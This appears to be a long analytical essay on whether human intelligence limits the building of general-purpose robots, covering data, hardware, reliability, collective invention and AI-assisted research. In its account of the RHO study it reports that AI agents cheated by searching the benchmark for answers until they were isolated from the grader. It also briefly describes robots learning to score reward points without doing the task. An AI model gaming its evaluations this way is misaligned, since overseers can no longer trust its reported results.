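A reader pointed out in a comment on Brooks's essay that a woman born without a sense of touch lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires, and that nobody without touch can pick the right object out of a bag they can't see into. This is a good argument that some tasks require touch. But a general-purpose robot only has to do most physical tasks, and its makers could put a camera in its hand.

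Another reader compared touch to the real-world experience that many researchers once thought machines needed to master language. Language models turned out not to need it, which Brooks admits in the essay surprised him. His argument about images has also weakened, because many newer vision networks, including the one in the π0 models, don't use convolution. They divide a picture into patches and learn from data how the patches relate. Engineers still decide how to divide the picture, but they build in less than they used to.

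The films of the match show that touch makes delicate work much easier for people, but not that video-trained robots will learn nothing useful. Robots have since got better at folding laundry, a task that suits them. The roboticist Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks whom the essay quotes, estimates that robots trained by remote control are accurate to within one to three centimetres. That is enough for towels and T-shirts, which a robot can also fold without feeling them or pressing hard. It isn't enough for buttoning a shirt, which Goldberg described in December 2025 as far beyond what robots could do.

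If touch turns out to be essential, engineers will need better sensors and ways to record their readings. A group at MIT has built a device that holds a robot hand parallel to a person's hand, about ten centimetres away. The robot hand copies the person's finger movements and records what its touch sensors detect, and the person feels the forces on the robot hand's joints.

Brooks also thinks robots may be learning the wrong kind of thing. Most are trained to choose a movement from what they sense at that moment, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. Some newer models choose a smaller goal in words before they move, and others keep a memory of earlier images. Brooks may be right that robots need something more, but researchers have so far thought of ways to supply it.

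### The shortage of data

Goldberg thinks a lack of data is the main problem. One person would need about 100,000 years to read all the text that a large language model learns from. Robots need recordings that combine video with the commands that moved the robot. *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) says the largest such collection reported at the time contained about one year of data.

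Engineers can't easily fill the data gap from other sources. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but computers can't recover exact finger movements from it. Simulation works well for flying and walking but is unreliable for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Goldberg calls both problems grand challenges, and solving them may well take new ideas.

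Companies have meanwhile been collecting far more data, so it is misleading to assume that the rate of collection will stay the same. Physical Intelligence trained π0 on about 10,000 hours of robot data in 2024. By July 2026 the Chinese company Xiaomi was training on more than 100,000 hours, according to the title of a paper cited in *XPolicyLab* (2026). The largest collections thus grew roughly tenfold in 21 months, to about 11 years of recording. Reaching 100,000 years would take almost four more tenfold increases, or about seven years at the same pace. Nobody knows whether companies could afford to keep that up, or whether robots need as much data as language models do.

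More data seems to help. LingBot-VLA, a model from early 2026, improved steadily as its training data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. Companies are now paying for variety as well as quantity. The start-up Asimov gives people in San Francisco a free three-hour clean if they let the cleaner wear sensors. AgiBot has a "data factory" in Shanghai where people operate robots in a mock convenience store. The Hindustan Times article also quotes an estimate that 10,000 working robots could gather data faster than YouTube gains videos.

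Variety matters because researchers don't know what they have left out of their laboratory tests. Goldberg and his students taught a robot to pick almost anything out of a bin, including visitors' car keys. When they founded Ambi Robotics to sort parcels, they realized they had never tested bags. A suction cup that lands on a fold loses its grip as the bag unfolds. The company adapted its machines, which have now sorted more than 100 million packages and collected the equivalent of 22 years of data.

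Goldberg recommends starting with such narrow jobs and combining learning with traditional engineering, so that working robots gather the data for more general ones. According to The Robot Report, researchers from MIT, Georgia Tech and ETH Zurich have summarised a heated debate among roboticists over whether to rely on more data or on traditional engineering. Goldberg accepts that learning will eventually win out over traditional engineering and produce general-purpose robots, but he doubts that this will happen soon.

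### Hands, homes and months of work

A good hand is only one part of a robot that can work in a home. The Economist article in the Hindustan Times says that the best robot hands now match or surpass the dexterity of a human hand. But in July 2026, Brooks wrote that no laboratory had demonstrated a robot that could get around just about any American home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps between furniture.

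The article also uses "dexterity" in a narrow sense. It cites Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, who says that robot hands can't match the sensitivity of human ones. People can easily find a grain of sand by touch. If dexterity includes touch and control of force, the best robot hands still fall short. In January 2026, Axios' *Why a humanoid robot isn't ready to take your job* called humanoids' hands too clumsy for most jobs. In OODA Loop's *The hands problem holding back the humanoid revolution*, Kevin Lynch of Northwestern University, who works with a consortium developing robot hands, says the goal is useful dexterity in ten years.

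Brooks goes too far in dismissing the homes in humanoid demonstrations as film sets. Robots using π0.5, though not humanoids, cleaned homes that were new to them. But cleaning a few rooms falls far short of getting around nearly every home, and those robots had wheels, so they couldn't climb stairs.

If a person can do a task by controlling a robot remotely, the robot's body is good enough for that task and the robot needs better control. Surgeons, for example, operate this way with very simple grippers. Goldberg says that Chinese companies make about a hundred different hands, some of which look and move much like human ones, yet none can tie a shoelace on its own. For many tasks, then, better hands wouldn't be enough. If the person fails, the body isn't necessarily the obstacle, because the remote controls may be at fault.

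Legs are a more serious hardware problem. Humanoids balance by using powerful motors to move stiff legs, which can swing into anyone nearby if the robot falls. Larger humanoids are more dangerous because doubling every length multiplies the mass by 2³, or eight. A leg swinging at the same speed then carries eight times the energy. The body also falls from twice the height, so the energy of the fall is 16 times as great. Brooks advises staying at least three metres away from a full-sized robot when it is walking.

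A commenter on the essay, who appears to work for Agility Robotics, replied that software can now make motors behave like springs. The commenter added that a factory can keep its robots in a separate area, and that 24 months was a conservative estimate for a robot that could safely work among people. Brooks doubted it would happen that soon. Separation wouldn't work in a home, where a robot might have to help someone out of bed. Wheels would avoid much of the danger, and Brooks expects many future "humanoids" to have them.

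Even a robot that can do a task may not be able to do it every day. Suppose that a robot in a commercial laundry folds 300 shirts a day and succeeds 99% of the time. It will fail three times a day. To fail only once a month, it needs a success rate of about 99.99%:

1 failure / (300 × 30 folds) = 1 / 9,000 ≈ 0.011%

That means cutting the failure rate by a factor of 90, or halving it between six and seven times. Physical Intelligence's robots roughly halved their failure rate on their hardest task by learning from their own attempts. Parts also wear out. The New York company Reflex wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends, which would take about five and a half years at 10,000 bends a day.

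Brooks thinks making a technology work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than making it work at first. Sales of humanoids so far are consistent with this view. More than 60% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, data collection or research, according to the research firm Counterpoint.

Prices are falling quickly. A humanoid like the one that cost Righetti's laboratory about $1 million in the mid-2000s now costs around $50,000. The average price of a humanoid from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, though part of the drop may reflect customers buying smaller models. Brooks, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), had been less hopeful. He reasoned that machines that do physical work are perhaps four times as large as they need to be, so their price might fall by a factor of four. The drop in Unitree's average price is already a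 factor of 3.6.

### How to recognise a cognitive limit

Shortages of data, weak hardware, poor reliability and high prices are practical limits, and none of them suggests that people aren't clever enough to build general-purpose robots. Robotics may also still need new ideas, such as a way to simulate contact accurately or to record touch, and a lack of ideas could be a sign of a cognitive limit. But nobody has shown that people couldn't understand these ideas, and researchers can already describe what they are looking for.

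If the limits of human thinking were the obstacle, progress should stop even as money, data and computing power kept growing. A stall alone would not prove a limit, because people might not have had the right idea yet. It would be better evidence if a non-human solver built a general-purpose robot by a method that people couldn't follow even after long study.

In 1961 Heinrich Ernst, a student at MIT, had a computer-controlled arm picking up and stacking blocks. The usual robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s. Researchers' limited success since then is weak evidence that they have already reached a cognitive limit, because for most of that time they had very little data and slow computers. Those conditions have changed only in the last few years. In May 2025, Brooks wrote in *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* that large technology companies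 were spending tens of billions of dollars on humanoids.

Robots have improved since then. On the 50 tasks that appeared in both the 2025 and 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenges, the average score of Larchenko and colleagues' trained model rose from 0.260 to 0.371, even though the organisers had cut the time limit by a quarter. The team credits longer training, more demonstrations, model improvements and bug fixes. One would expect gains like these if practical limits were the main obstacle.

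They don't rule out a later cognitive limit, because people might solve the easier parts of a problem and then get stuck. Scores can also rise without robots becoming more general, as they did on LIBERO. The best measures are how often robots succeed in homes and at tasks that are new to them, and how long they work between failures. If these measures stayed flat for a decade while data and computing power grew a thousandfold, Brooks's worry would deserve much more weight.

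No non-human solver has yet succeeded by a method that people can't follow. Astra is the nearest candidate, since it did tasks on which the team's own model had failed, but its method was easy to follow. It measured where things were, made one movement, looked at the result and wrote down what had worked, using tools and a practice routine that people had designed.

Nobody can read Astra's methods from its weights, but this is true of most large trained networks, so it isn't a sign of a cognitive limit. The relevant test is whether engineers can understand how a solver arrived at its design well enough to do it again themselves. If a machine finds the missing idea for general-purpose robots and engineers understand it within a week, then people were able to understand the idea all along and only needed to find it.

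## Solving problems with teams, tools and AI

Brooks asked whether "we" are smart enough, and the answer depends partly on who "we" includes. No engineer could build a general-purpose robot alone, but that is also true of a modern car. The relevant limits are those of the largest group that can work on the problem, aided by any machines it can build.

### Groups that know more than their members

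In *Innovation in the collective brain*, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) compare a society to a brain, with people as the neurons. They argue that an invention doesn't depend on any particular genius, just as a thought doesn't depend on any particular neuron. People rely on more inherited know-how than anyone could recreate in a lifetime, and they can use it without knowing why it works.

Muthukrishna and Henrich argue that new ideas come from luck, small improvements and combinations of existing ideas. Charles Goodyear discovered how to harden rubber when some accidentally touched a hot stove. At least 22 people invented incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both thought of natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus and travelling among islands. Muthukrishna and Henrich think such coincidences happen because people who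 know the same things tend to combine them in the same way. If so, robotics may not depend on one exceptional person for the ideas it needs. But the two researchers admit they rely on well-known cases, because nobody has studied a random sample of inventions.

A simple model that Henrich published in 2004 explains why numbers matter. In each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Learners fall short by α on average, but their results vary, and a few do better than the person they copied. If N is the number of learners and β measures how much their results vary, the best learner differs from the previous best, on average, by:

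change in skill = β ln N − α

Suppose α is 5 and β is 1. With 100 learners, ln N is about 4.6, so the best skill drops by 0.4 each generation and the group loses its craft over time. With 1,000 learners, the best skill rises by 1.9 each generation, although the learners are no cleverer.

Some evidence supports the model. On Pacific islands, larger and better-connected populations had more tools and more complex ones. In a laboratory experiment that started with experts, skill declined faster when each learner had fewer people to copy. Muthukrishna and Henrich add that too much contact can hold a group back, because everyone ends up copying the same things.

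Engineers can also divide a project that is too big for any one of them. One team designs a robot's hand, a second writes the software that controls its motors, and a third trains its neural network. Each team has to know what the other parts do, but not how they do it. One person's memory and lifespan are therefore a poor guide to what people can build together.

Adding people helps much less if the obstacle is cognitive closure, because somebody in the group has to be able to make an improvement or at least recognise one. A million rats working together would not discover prime numbers. If the obstacle is an idea that nobody has had yet, however, each extra person adds another chance that somebody will have it.

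### The rising cost of new ideas

As a group's knowledge grows, its new members have more to learn. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this the burden of knowledge. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), he argues that innovators can respond by studying longer and specialising more narrowly. But each can then do less alone, so they need larger teams, and economic growth may suffer. Robotics seems especially exposed to this problem, because a robot combines mechanics, electronics, control theory and machine learning.

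New discoveries can also make old knowledge unnecessary. The blog post *against the burden of knowledge* notes that astronomers who replaced circular orbits with ellipses didn't need to know the elaborate older system that put the Earth at the centre. Computer vision researchers can likewise now do without most of the hand-written methods that their predecessors spent years learning. The burden of knowledge therefore doesn't grow with every advance, and the next big idea in robotics might reduce it.

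Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tried to measure how much more effort progress now takes. (This Jones is Charles Jones, another economist.) They divide the growth rate of a technology by the number of people working to improve it:

research productivity = growth rate / number of researchers

For decades, chip makers doubled the density of their chips about every two years, but sustaining that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. By this measure, a researcher's productivity fell to less than an eighteenth of its earlier level. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) puts the decline at about 6.8% a year, which halves productivity roughly every ten years. Across the US economy, research productivity halves every 13 years, according to the study, as quoted by Wladawsky-Berger.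 The blog Nintil points to a later study that extended the finding beyond the United States.

Critics mainly object to measuring progress by its growth rate. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that 25 doublings make a chip about 32 million times as dense. If an early chip has a density of one unit, the first doubling added one unit, and the 26th would add about 32 million. If the 26th takes 18 times as many researchers as the first, each of them adds almost 1.8 million times as much density as a researcher did in the early 1970s. So research productivity has fallen 18-fold if one counts doublings, but risen more than a million-fold if one counts units of density.

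For robots, counting doublings seems closer to what users care about, since halving the failure rate doubles the time between failures. Suppose that each halving costs twice as much as the one before. Seven halvings would cut failures by a factor of 128, and together they would cost 127 times as much as the first:

1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 = 127

A large industry might well pay the rising cost of research. That cost is a practical limit, because more effort still produces progress, as it did for the chip makers. If cognitive closure prevented people from understanding the problem, adding researchers would achieve nothing.

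A problem can still be beyond human reach in practice if the effort it requires grows faster than people can supply it. If research effort in the United States had to double every 13 years, in 130 years it would have to be about a thousand times today's level. That would take more researchers than the country has people, unless machines did some of the research.

### How the Riemann hypothesis fell

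Machines have already begun to do research, most famously on the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It concerns a function that encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Under the hypothesis, every input that makes the function zero has a real part of one half, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If it is true, the primes are spread along the number line about as evenly as they could be.

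On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of a mathematical statement that nobody had been able to prove for 167 years. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model.

Alpöge chose the approach. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of an analogous result for a simpler counterpart of the whole numbers. Stepanov used a calculus technique that fails for the whole numbers, so Alpöge replaced it with a chain of mathematical transformations called theta lifts.

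Claude then worked out how long the chain had to be. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Claude suggested the square root of X, a quantity in the argument. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps and wrote that it "far outpaced me near the finish line." A Japanese report, HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), dates the start of serious work to 6 October and the breakthrough to 15 November. It adds that Claude's ideas were especially important in combining existing techniques into a new proof. Muthukrishna and Henrich describe human inventors as also combining existing ideas into new ones.

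The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from basic axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. For example, from "A is true" and "A implies B", it accepts "B is true". The check doesn't depend on why a step is useful, and the kernel rejects the proof if there is a single gap.

People still had to check that Lean had verified the right statement. Someone could have stated the hypothesis wrongly or included it as an assumption. HeadTopics reports that a reviewer named Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files, confirmed that the theorem matched the definition in Lean's standard library, and found that the proof used only the three usual axioms. One independent checker accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and another in just over three.

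Using several checkers helps because separately written programs are unlikely to share a bug, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. Two of the checkers have been formally proven unable to accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Lean community certified Alpöge's proof as correct the day after it was announced.

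People can understand the theorem and the general strategy, but nobody has read the whole argument yet. Claude's draft is more than 250,000 pages long and would take almost 14 years to read at 50 pages a day. Alpöge said he wasn't yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". He intends to learn them and write the proof up properly.

The main obstacle to following the proof may be its length, a practical limit that a shorter version could remove. Nothing so far suggests that the proof contains a concept people can't form, although it is too early to be sure.

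AI can also help check people's own work. Anthropic reports that Claude, working largely on its own, took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a statement about powers of whole numbers that Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s.

### If AI can solve what people can't

People might be unable to work out how to build a general-purpose robot but still be able to build an AI that could, just as a person who can't lift a car can build a jack. In that case, human cognitive limits wouldn't have to stop us from getting such robots.

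This argument works only if people can build such an AI and the AI can build a general-purpose robot.

People could train Claude without designing its mathematical abilities step by step. The first condition therefore isn't necessarily circular, even if one thinks, as Brooks does, that people may not be clever enough to build minds like their own. The Riemann proof is good evidence that training can produce a system that outpaces an expert in the expert's own field. It doesn't settle the matter for robotics, which requires different knowledge and a different kind of test. It also doesn't prove that mathematicians would never have found a proof by themselves.

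The second condition is uncertain because today's AI systems learned largely from human writing. They might have picked up human blind spots, including the narrow range of hypotheses that Chomsky attributes to the human mind. Claude's proof doesn't rule this out, because it combined techniques that people already had. But many problems that people have failed to solve may need only a new combination of known techniques.

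AI could raise the limit without being cleverer than the best engineers. Every human specialist spends decades learning and can pass on only part of what they know. A company can train one model on the literature of many fields and then run thousands of copies. This eases the burden of knowledge that Jones describes and gives the collective brain many more members. If the obstacle to general-purpose robots is a missing idea or an enormous amount of work, such help could be enough to overcome it.

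So Brooks's worry about human intelligence could be right but make little difference to when robots arrive. It would still matter if people couldn't build good enough AI, or chose not to use it.

### A proof is easier to check than a robot

The proof assistant Lean can check a mathematical proof in minutes, while engineers have to try a robot out in the world. Mathematicians can also write the Riemann hypothesis in a few lines of code, which nobody can do for a task like "tidy the living room without breaking anything".

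*When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that write programs for robots, focuses on the difficulty of testing those programs. Ordinary software usually comes with tests that are easy to repeat after every change. A physical test ties up a robot, and someone or something has to decide whether the robot succeeded. AI systems that make this decision from images are often wrong. The best of 13 such systems had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would score 0.5.

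An error rate like that does more harm when a search tries many designs. Suppose that only one design in 100 works, and that the judge is wrong about 23% of the good designs and 23% of the bad ones. Among 100 designs, it will pass 0.77 good ones and 22.8 bad ones on average:

0.77 / (0.77 + 22.77) ≈ 3%

So about 97% of the designs that pass don't work. Testing them again would help, unless the judge makes the same mistake each time. With the proof checker Lean, by contrast, an AI can try any number of bad proofs with little risk that one will pass.

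Simulators are also used to judge designs, and their mistakes can be just as serious. In *RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026), AI agents designed small robots from toy-style bricks, motors and a 3D-printed part to cross obstacles such as a ramp, a wall and a hanging rope. The first simulator relied on published data about the parts. The researchers built all fifteen designs that passed in it, but none crossed its real obstacle in 44 total tries. In the simulator, for example, one kind of pin could resist more than five times as much twisting as the real pin could.

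An AI agent then requested measurements of the parts, compared videos of the failures with the simulation and corrected the simulator. After that, 66% of the designs that passed in simulation also worked in reality. The figure was 73% on the two easier difficulty levels, and it rose to 93% after the agents were shown videos of the failures and redesigned the robots. The process was slow because the researchers built the 135 robots by hand, which took an estimated 240 hours with repairs and testing, or nearly two hours per robot.

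Physical tests therefore limit how much AI can speed up robotics. Suppose a project would take ten years, including four years of physical tests. Even if AI did all the other work instantly, the project would still take four years. To finish sooner, engineers would have to run more tests at once or rely on fewer.

Running more tests at once speeds up learning, but not in proportion to the number of robots. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) had AI agents experiment with real two-armed robots. One robot took about five hours to learn to push a T-shaped block into place, and eight robots working in parallel took about two. The eight robots therefore used roughly 16 hours of robot time instead of five, partly because the agents spent more time reading each other's work.

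Engineers can also get by with fewer tests. Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues (2026), in *SimEX*, let AI agents practise in a rough simulation before they touched a robot. The procedure for each physical trial was as follows:

1. The robot attempts the task once while the system records it.
2. The agent replays the attempt in simulation, and corrects the simulator if the two don't match.
3. The agent thinks of several possible causes of any failure and writes a different repair for each.
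4. It tests the repairs in the corrected simulator and picks one for the next physical trial.

With ten minutes of robot time per type of task, the system succeeded in 26 of 30 trials, which included folding towels and scanning barcodes. The best rival method succeeded in three. This is strong evidence that a simulator doesn't have to be exact to save a lot of robot time. But the tasks took place at one workstation, and a general-purpose robot would have to work in places that nobody had simulated.

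The cost of testing is again a practical limit, which human engineers also face. It makes it less likely that AI will solve robotics as quickly as it has solved problems in mathematics, but it isn't evidence that human intelligence sets the limit.

### AI compared with human roboticists

Engineers who train robots by trial and reward need a reward function, a formula that scores the robot's behaviour. It might give a robot hand more points as the hand gets closer to a bottle cap, and more still as the cap turns. Writing a good one takes skill, because a robot trained on a careless formula will learn to score points without doing the task. In 2023, a system called Eureka used a language model to write reward functions and revise them based on training results.

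*RF-Agent* (2026) describes a more capable successor to Eureka. Even when it used a small language model, its reward functions beat those of human experts in nearly all of one set of simulated tasks, which Eureka's did not. On some tasks with two robot hands, such as stacking blocks, Eureka reached less than half of human performance, while the new system matched or slightly exceeded it. These results compare AI with experts directly, but only at writing reward functions and only in simulation. People had already chosen the tasks and built the simulator.

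AI systems also write complete control programs. In *RHO*, Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues (2026) had agents write, test and revise collections of files that control a robot arm. The programs succeeded 45% of the time on a version of the LIBERO tasks with rearranged objects and altered instructions, compared with about 13% for π0.5, the model that had cleaned unfamiliar homes. In early attempts, the agents cheated by looking for answers in the benchmark, so the researchers had to isolate them from the program that graded them.

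In the ENPIRE experiments, the agents did much of a researcher's job. They used a few minutes of examples of success and failure to write programs that detected whether a task had worked, and they wrote others that put the objects back for the next attempt. Then they read research papers, proposed changes to the training method and tested them on the robots. The robots reached a 99% success rate on tasks such as inserting pins into four-millimetre holes and cutting a zip tie. On pin insertion, they reached that rate sooner than robots trained with a leading method that relies on human guidance.

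The 99% allows for retries. If the tries were independent, a robot that succeeded only 44% of the time on each one would reach 99% within eight:

1 − (1 − 0.44)^8 ≈ 0.99

In practice, a robot's attempts aren't independent, because it can react to what went wrong. Xiao and colleagues, who include Goldberg, count this ability to recover as part of the skill. That is reasonable for a pin, which the robot can try again, but not for a wine glass, which it may break on the first attempt. All three AI systems they tested solved the T-shaped block task in simulation, but two failed it on the real robot.

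*Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI agents on hard tasks with many kinds of simulated robot. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, solved 77% of 391 tasks when it could read the exact state of the simulation and restart freely. When it had only the robot's sensors and generally couldn't restart, as with a real robot, it solved 30% of the same tasks. Being able to restart helped it more than knowing exactly where everything was. An AI engineer with a good simulator can retry freely, but a real robot can't undo a mistake such as dropping a meal.

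Anthropic compared people and AI more directly. In *Project Fetch* (2025), eight of its researchers, none of them roboticists, tried to program robot dogs to fetch a beach ball. The four who could use Claude took about half as long as the others. In the project's second phase, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave most of the same programming work to a newer Claude model, with almost no human help. The model took less than ten minutes to finish the four tasks that both human teams had completed, such as connecting to the dog's camera. The team with Claude had taken about three hours, and the other team six.

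But Claude couldn't get the dog to fetch the ball. It could move the dog behind the ball and knock the ball towards the starting point, but not with enough control to bring it back. One of the researchers, who had more experience with robots than the original volunteers, did program the dog to fetch. So Claude's large advantage in speed was over beginners, and mostly in connecting and configuring equipment. A more experienced person still did better at controlling the dog's movement.

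The least favourable result comes from *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (Fares and Herbold, 2026), a study of four engineers at a company that programs industrial robots. On two days, eight weeks apart, the engineers did typical jobs such as finding errors, reversing a robot's path and stacking batteries, sometimes with an AI agent and sometimes without. The agent didn't make them faster or their programs better, except when they had to write many nearly identical movement routines. When they worked with the agent, the engineers missed seeing the robot's movements in their simulation software.

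Four people are too few for a general conclusion, and the agent was far from the best available. The company's customers don't let it send their data to outside servers, so it used GPT-OSS 120B, a 2025 model that could run on a single local graphics processor. The solutions also improved by the second day, after the engineers gained experience and the researchers gave the agent automatic access to the robot's manual. The study is therefore weak evidence about what the strongest AI can do, but good evidence that an ordinary robotics company may not benefit from it right away.

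## Past success as evidence that a problem will be solved

Nobody has built a general-purpose robot yet, with or without help from AI, so anyone who expects one has to argue from other evidence. Optimists often argue from history:

1. People have solved many problems that once looked impossible.
2. Building a general-purpose robot is another problem that looks extremely hard.
3. So people will probably solve it too.

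Inferring from past successes that a problem will be solved is an induction, an argument from observed cases to a new one. It can be a good argument only if the observed cases are a fair sample.

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman asked Brooks whether people have to believe in the impossible to achieve it. Brooks agreed, and noted that the Moon landing in 1969 came only 66 years after the first powered flight in 1903. Brooks was 66 at the time of the interview. He added that iRobot's founders had to believe in a cleaning robot before they released one in 2002.

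Belief gets people to try, but it is poor evidence that they will succeed, because people who fail usually believed in their projects too. Wilbur Wright recalled in 1908 that he had told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in 1903, 48 years earlier than he had predicted. Fridman remarked that one of them had thought flight impossible only a year or so beforehand, but Wilbur had predicted a long delay.

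Brooks objects to people who see a demonstration and decide that the technology is finished. Fridman had ridden through Chandler, Arizona, in a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel, and he insisted that this was not a demonstration because he was an ordinary passenger. Brooks replied that he was objecting to people who conclude from such rides that engineers have solved the problem. A machine that works in a demonstration, under conditions its makers chose, must still work every day for strangers, at a price they will pay, before it is a finished product.

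The 66 years from the first powered flight to the Moon landing are also a favorable choice of dates. People who want to inspire an audience rarely choose the half-century after 1969. The Boeing 747 first flew that year, and today's airliners are no faster. Astronauts last walked on the Moon in 1972, and nobody went back for at least fifty years. Progress slowed because governments stopped paying, not because engineers had reached the limits of their intelligence.

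### How memory inflates the record

Suppose that people set themselves 100 hard goals and reach 70 of them. A generation later, people remember 95% of the successes, because they still use the results, but only 20% of the failures:

remembered successes = 0.95 × 70 = 66.5

remembered failures = 0.20 × 30 = 6

remembered success rate = 66.5 / (66.5 + 6) ≈ 92%

Someone who relied on memory would give a new goal an 8% chance of failing, when the true figure is 30%. If people had reached only 40 of the 100 goals, the distortion would be larger, because the remembered success rate would still be 76%. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the outcome we want to measure also determines which cases we see.

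People can also lose track of failures by redefining them. A company that sets out to build a household robot and ends up with a good vacuum cleaner may well call the project a success.

A complete record would fix these problems, but only its failures could indicate whether human ability has a limit. If there is a limit, every past success was within it, so people would have had the same successes without it.

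### Five goals and what delayed them

One remedy is to start with goals that people set before anyone knew whether they would be met. Five such goals are too few and too famous for estimating a success rate, but they show what can cause a long delay.

In 1799 the English engineer George Cayley sketched a flying machine with fixed wings and a separate means of propulsion. It took another century to build one that worked, partly because engines were too heavy for the power they produced. Inventors were also missing an idea. Many wanted an aircraft that would stay level by itself, whereas the Wrights, who made bicycles, let the pilot balance it continually. Money wasn't the main obstacle. The Wrights spent about $1,000, while Samuel Langley's machine, funded with $50,000 from the US War Department, fell into the Potomac River.

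Machine translation began with a demonstration of the kind Brooks warns about. In January 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM had a computer translate more than 60 Russian sentences, using 250 words and six rules of grammar. One of the leaders thought that useful translation might be three to five years away. In 1966, a committee advising the US government found that machines were slower and less accurate than human translators and cost twice as much. It also found no shortage of translators, so there was little demand for machine translation, and most of the funding disappeared. Researchers eventually solved the problem by having computers learn from huge numbers of existing translations. That idea was missing in 1954, but it would have been of little use then because nobody had the data or computing power.

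Go players have about 250 possible moves each turn, and it is hard to tell from the board who is winning. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go. Nineteen years later, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Faster computers helped, but programmers also needed new ideas, such as judging a position by playing many partly random games from it to the end, and training neural networks to suggest good moves.

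Fusion power has taken longer than its supporters expected, even though people knew from the start that fusion was possible. The Sun runs on it, and the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion within twenty years. In December 2022, a laboratory in California finally got more energy out of a fuel pellet than its lasers had put in, 3.15 megajoules against 2.05. But the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid, and no power station runs on fusion yet. Much of the delay came from hot fuel escaping magnetic fields in ways that early researchers hadn't foreseen. Low funding also slowed the work. In 1976, American planners estimated how soon they could build a fusion power plant at various levels of funding, and actual budgets later fell below the level at which they expected never to build one.

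The Hyperloop is the most recent of the five. In 2013 Elon Musk proposed sending passengers through nearly airless tubes at up to 1,220 kilometres an hour. When the company Hyperloop One closed ten years later, nobody had built a large-scale version (Fortune, 2023). Hyperloop One had raised more than half a billion dollars, according to newmobility.news' *Hyperloop dream hits another wall as Dutch pioneer Hardt goes bankrupt* (2026). The Dutch company Hardt made technical progress. Failory's *Another hyperloop crashed* describes more than 750 test runs on a 420-metre track, including successful lane changes. But Hardt reached only 85 kilometres an hour, about 7% of the top speed Musk had proposed, and went bankrupt in March 2026 when it couldn't raise more money.

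The Hyperloop's main obstacles seem to be cost and demand. No law of physics forbids it, but a tube between cities has to be hundreds of kilometres long and nearly airtight, and trains and planes already serve the same routes. Brooks wrote in August 2026 that every company formed to commercialise the idea had shut down. Work on magnetic trains in vacuum tubes still continues in India and China, according to Rollingstock World's *Another European hyperloop start-up goes bankrupt* (2026).

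Missing ideas helped to delay flight, machine translation and computer Go, and people could understand each idea once someone had it. These examples are subject to another selection effect, so they don't show that people can understand whatever they need to. If one of these goals had required an idea beyond human understanding, people wouldn't have reached it, and it would still be on the list of failures with the cause unknown.

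In 2021, Brooks told Fridman that the Hyperloop was much further off than SpaceX's reusable rockets had been. Engineers had landed rockets vertically before SpaceX did, the type of fin that steers its boosters dated from the 1960s, and launches already had an insurance industry. The Hyperloop needed many things that nobody had demonstrated. Counting the parts of a problem that someone has already solved is a better way to forecast than asking whether people once called it impossible. By that measure, general-purpose robots fall between reusable rockets and the Hyperloop. Robots have folded laundry and cleaned unfamiliar homes, but no laboratory has shown one that can get around nearly any home or go for months without failing.

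### What happened to thousands of stated goals

Japan has unusually good records of whether goals set in advance were later achieved. Roughly every five years since 1971, government-backed surveys have asked experts what science and technology might achieve over the next thirty years. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) describes how panels later judged the 4,320 goals in the first five surveys, including some repeats. About 70% had been at least partly achieved by 2009. *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (Institute for Future Engineering, 2023) gives about the same figure for 1,596 goals from surveys in the 1990s.

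Most of these successes were only partial. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) gives the results about twenty years after each survey. People had fully achieved 28% of the first survey's goals and partly achieved another 36%. For the fifth survey, the figures were 10% and 58%. The panels that judged success could also be generous. In 1992, experts expected that by 2017 there would be artificial intelligence that mimics the brain's thought process, and in 2009 a panel judged that researchers had already partly achieved it. By that standard, a robot vacuum cleaner might count as partial success at building a household robot.

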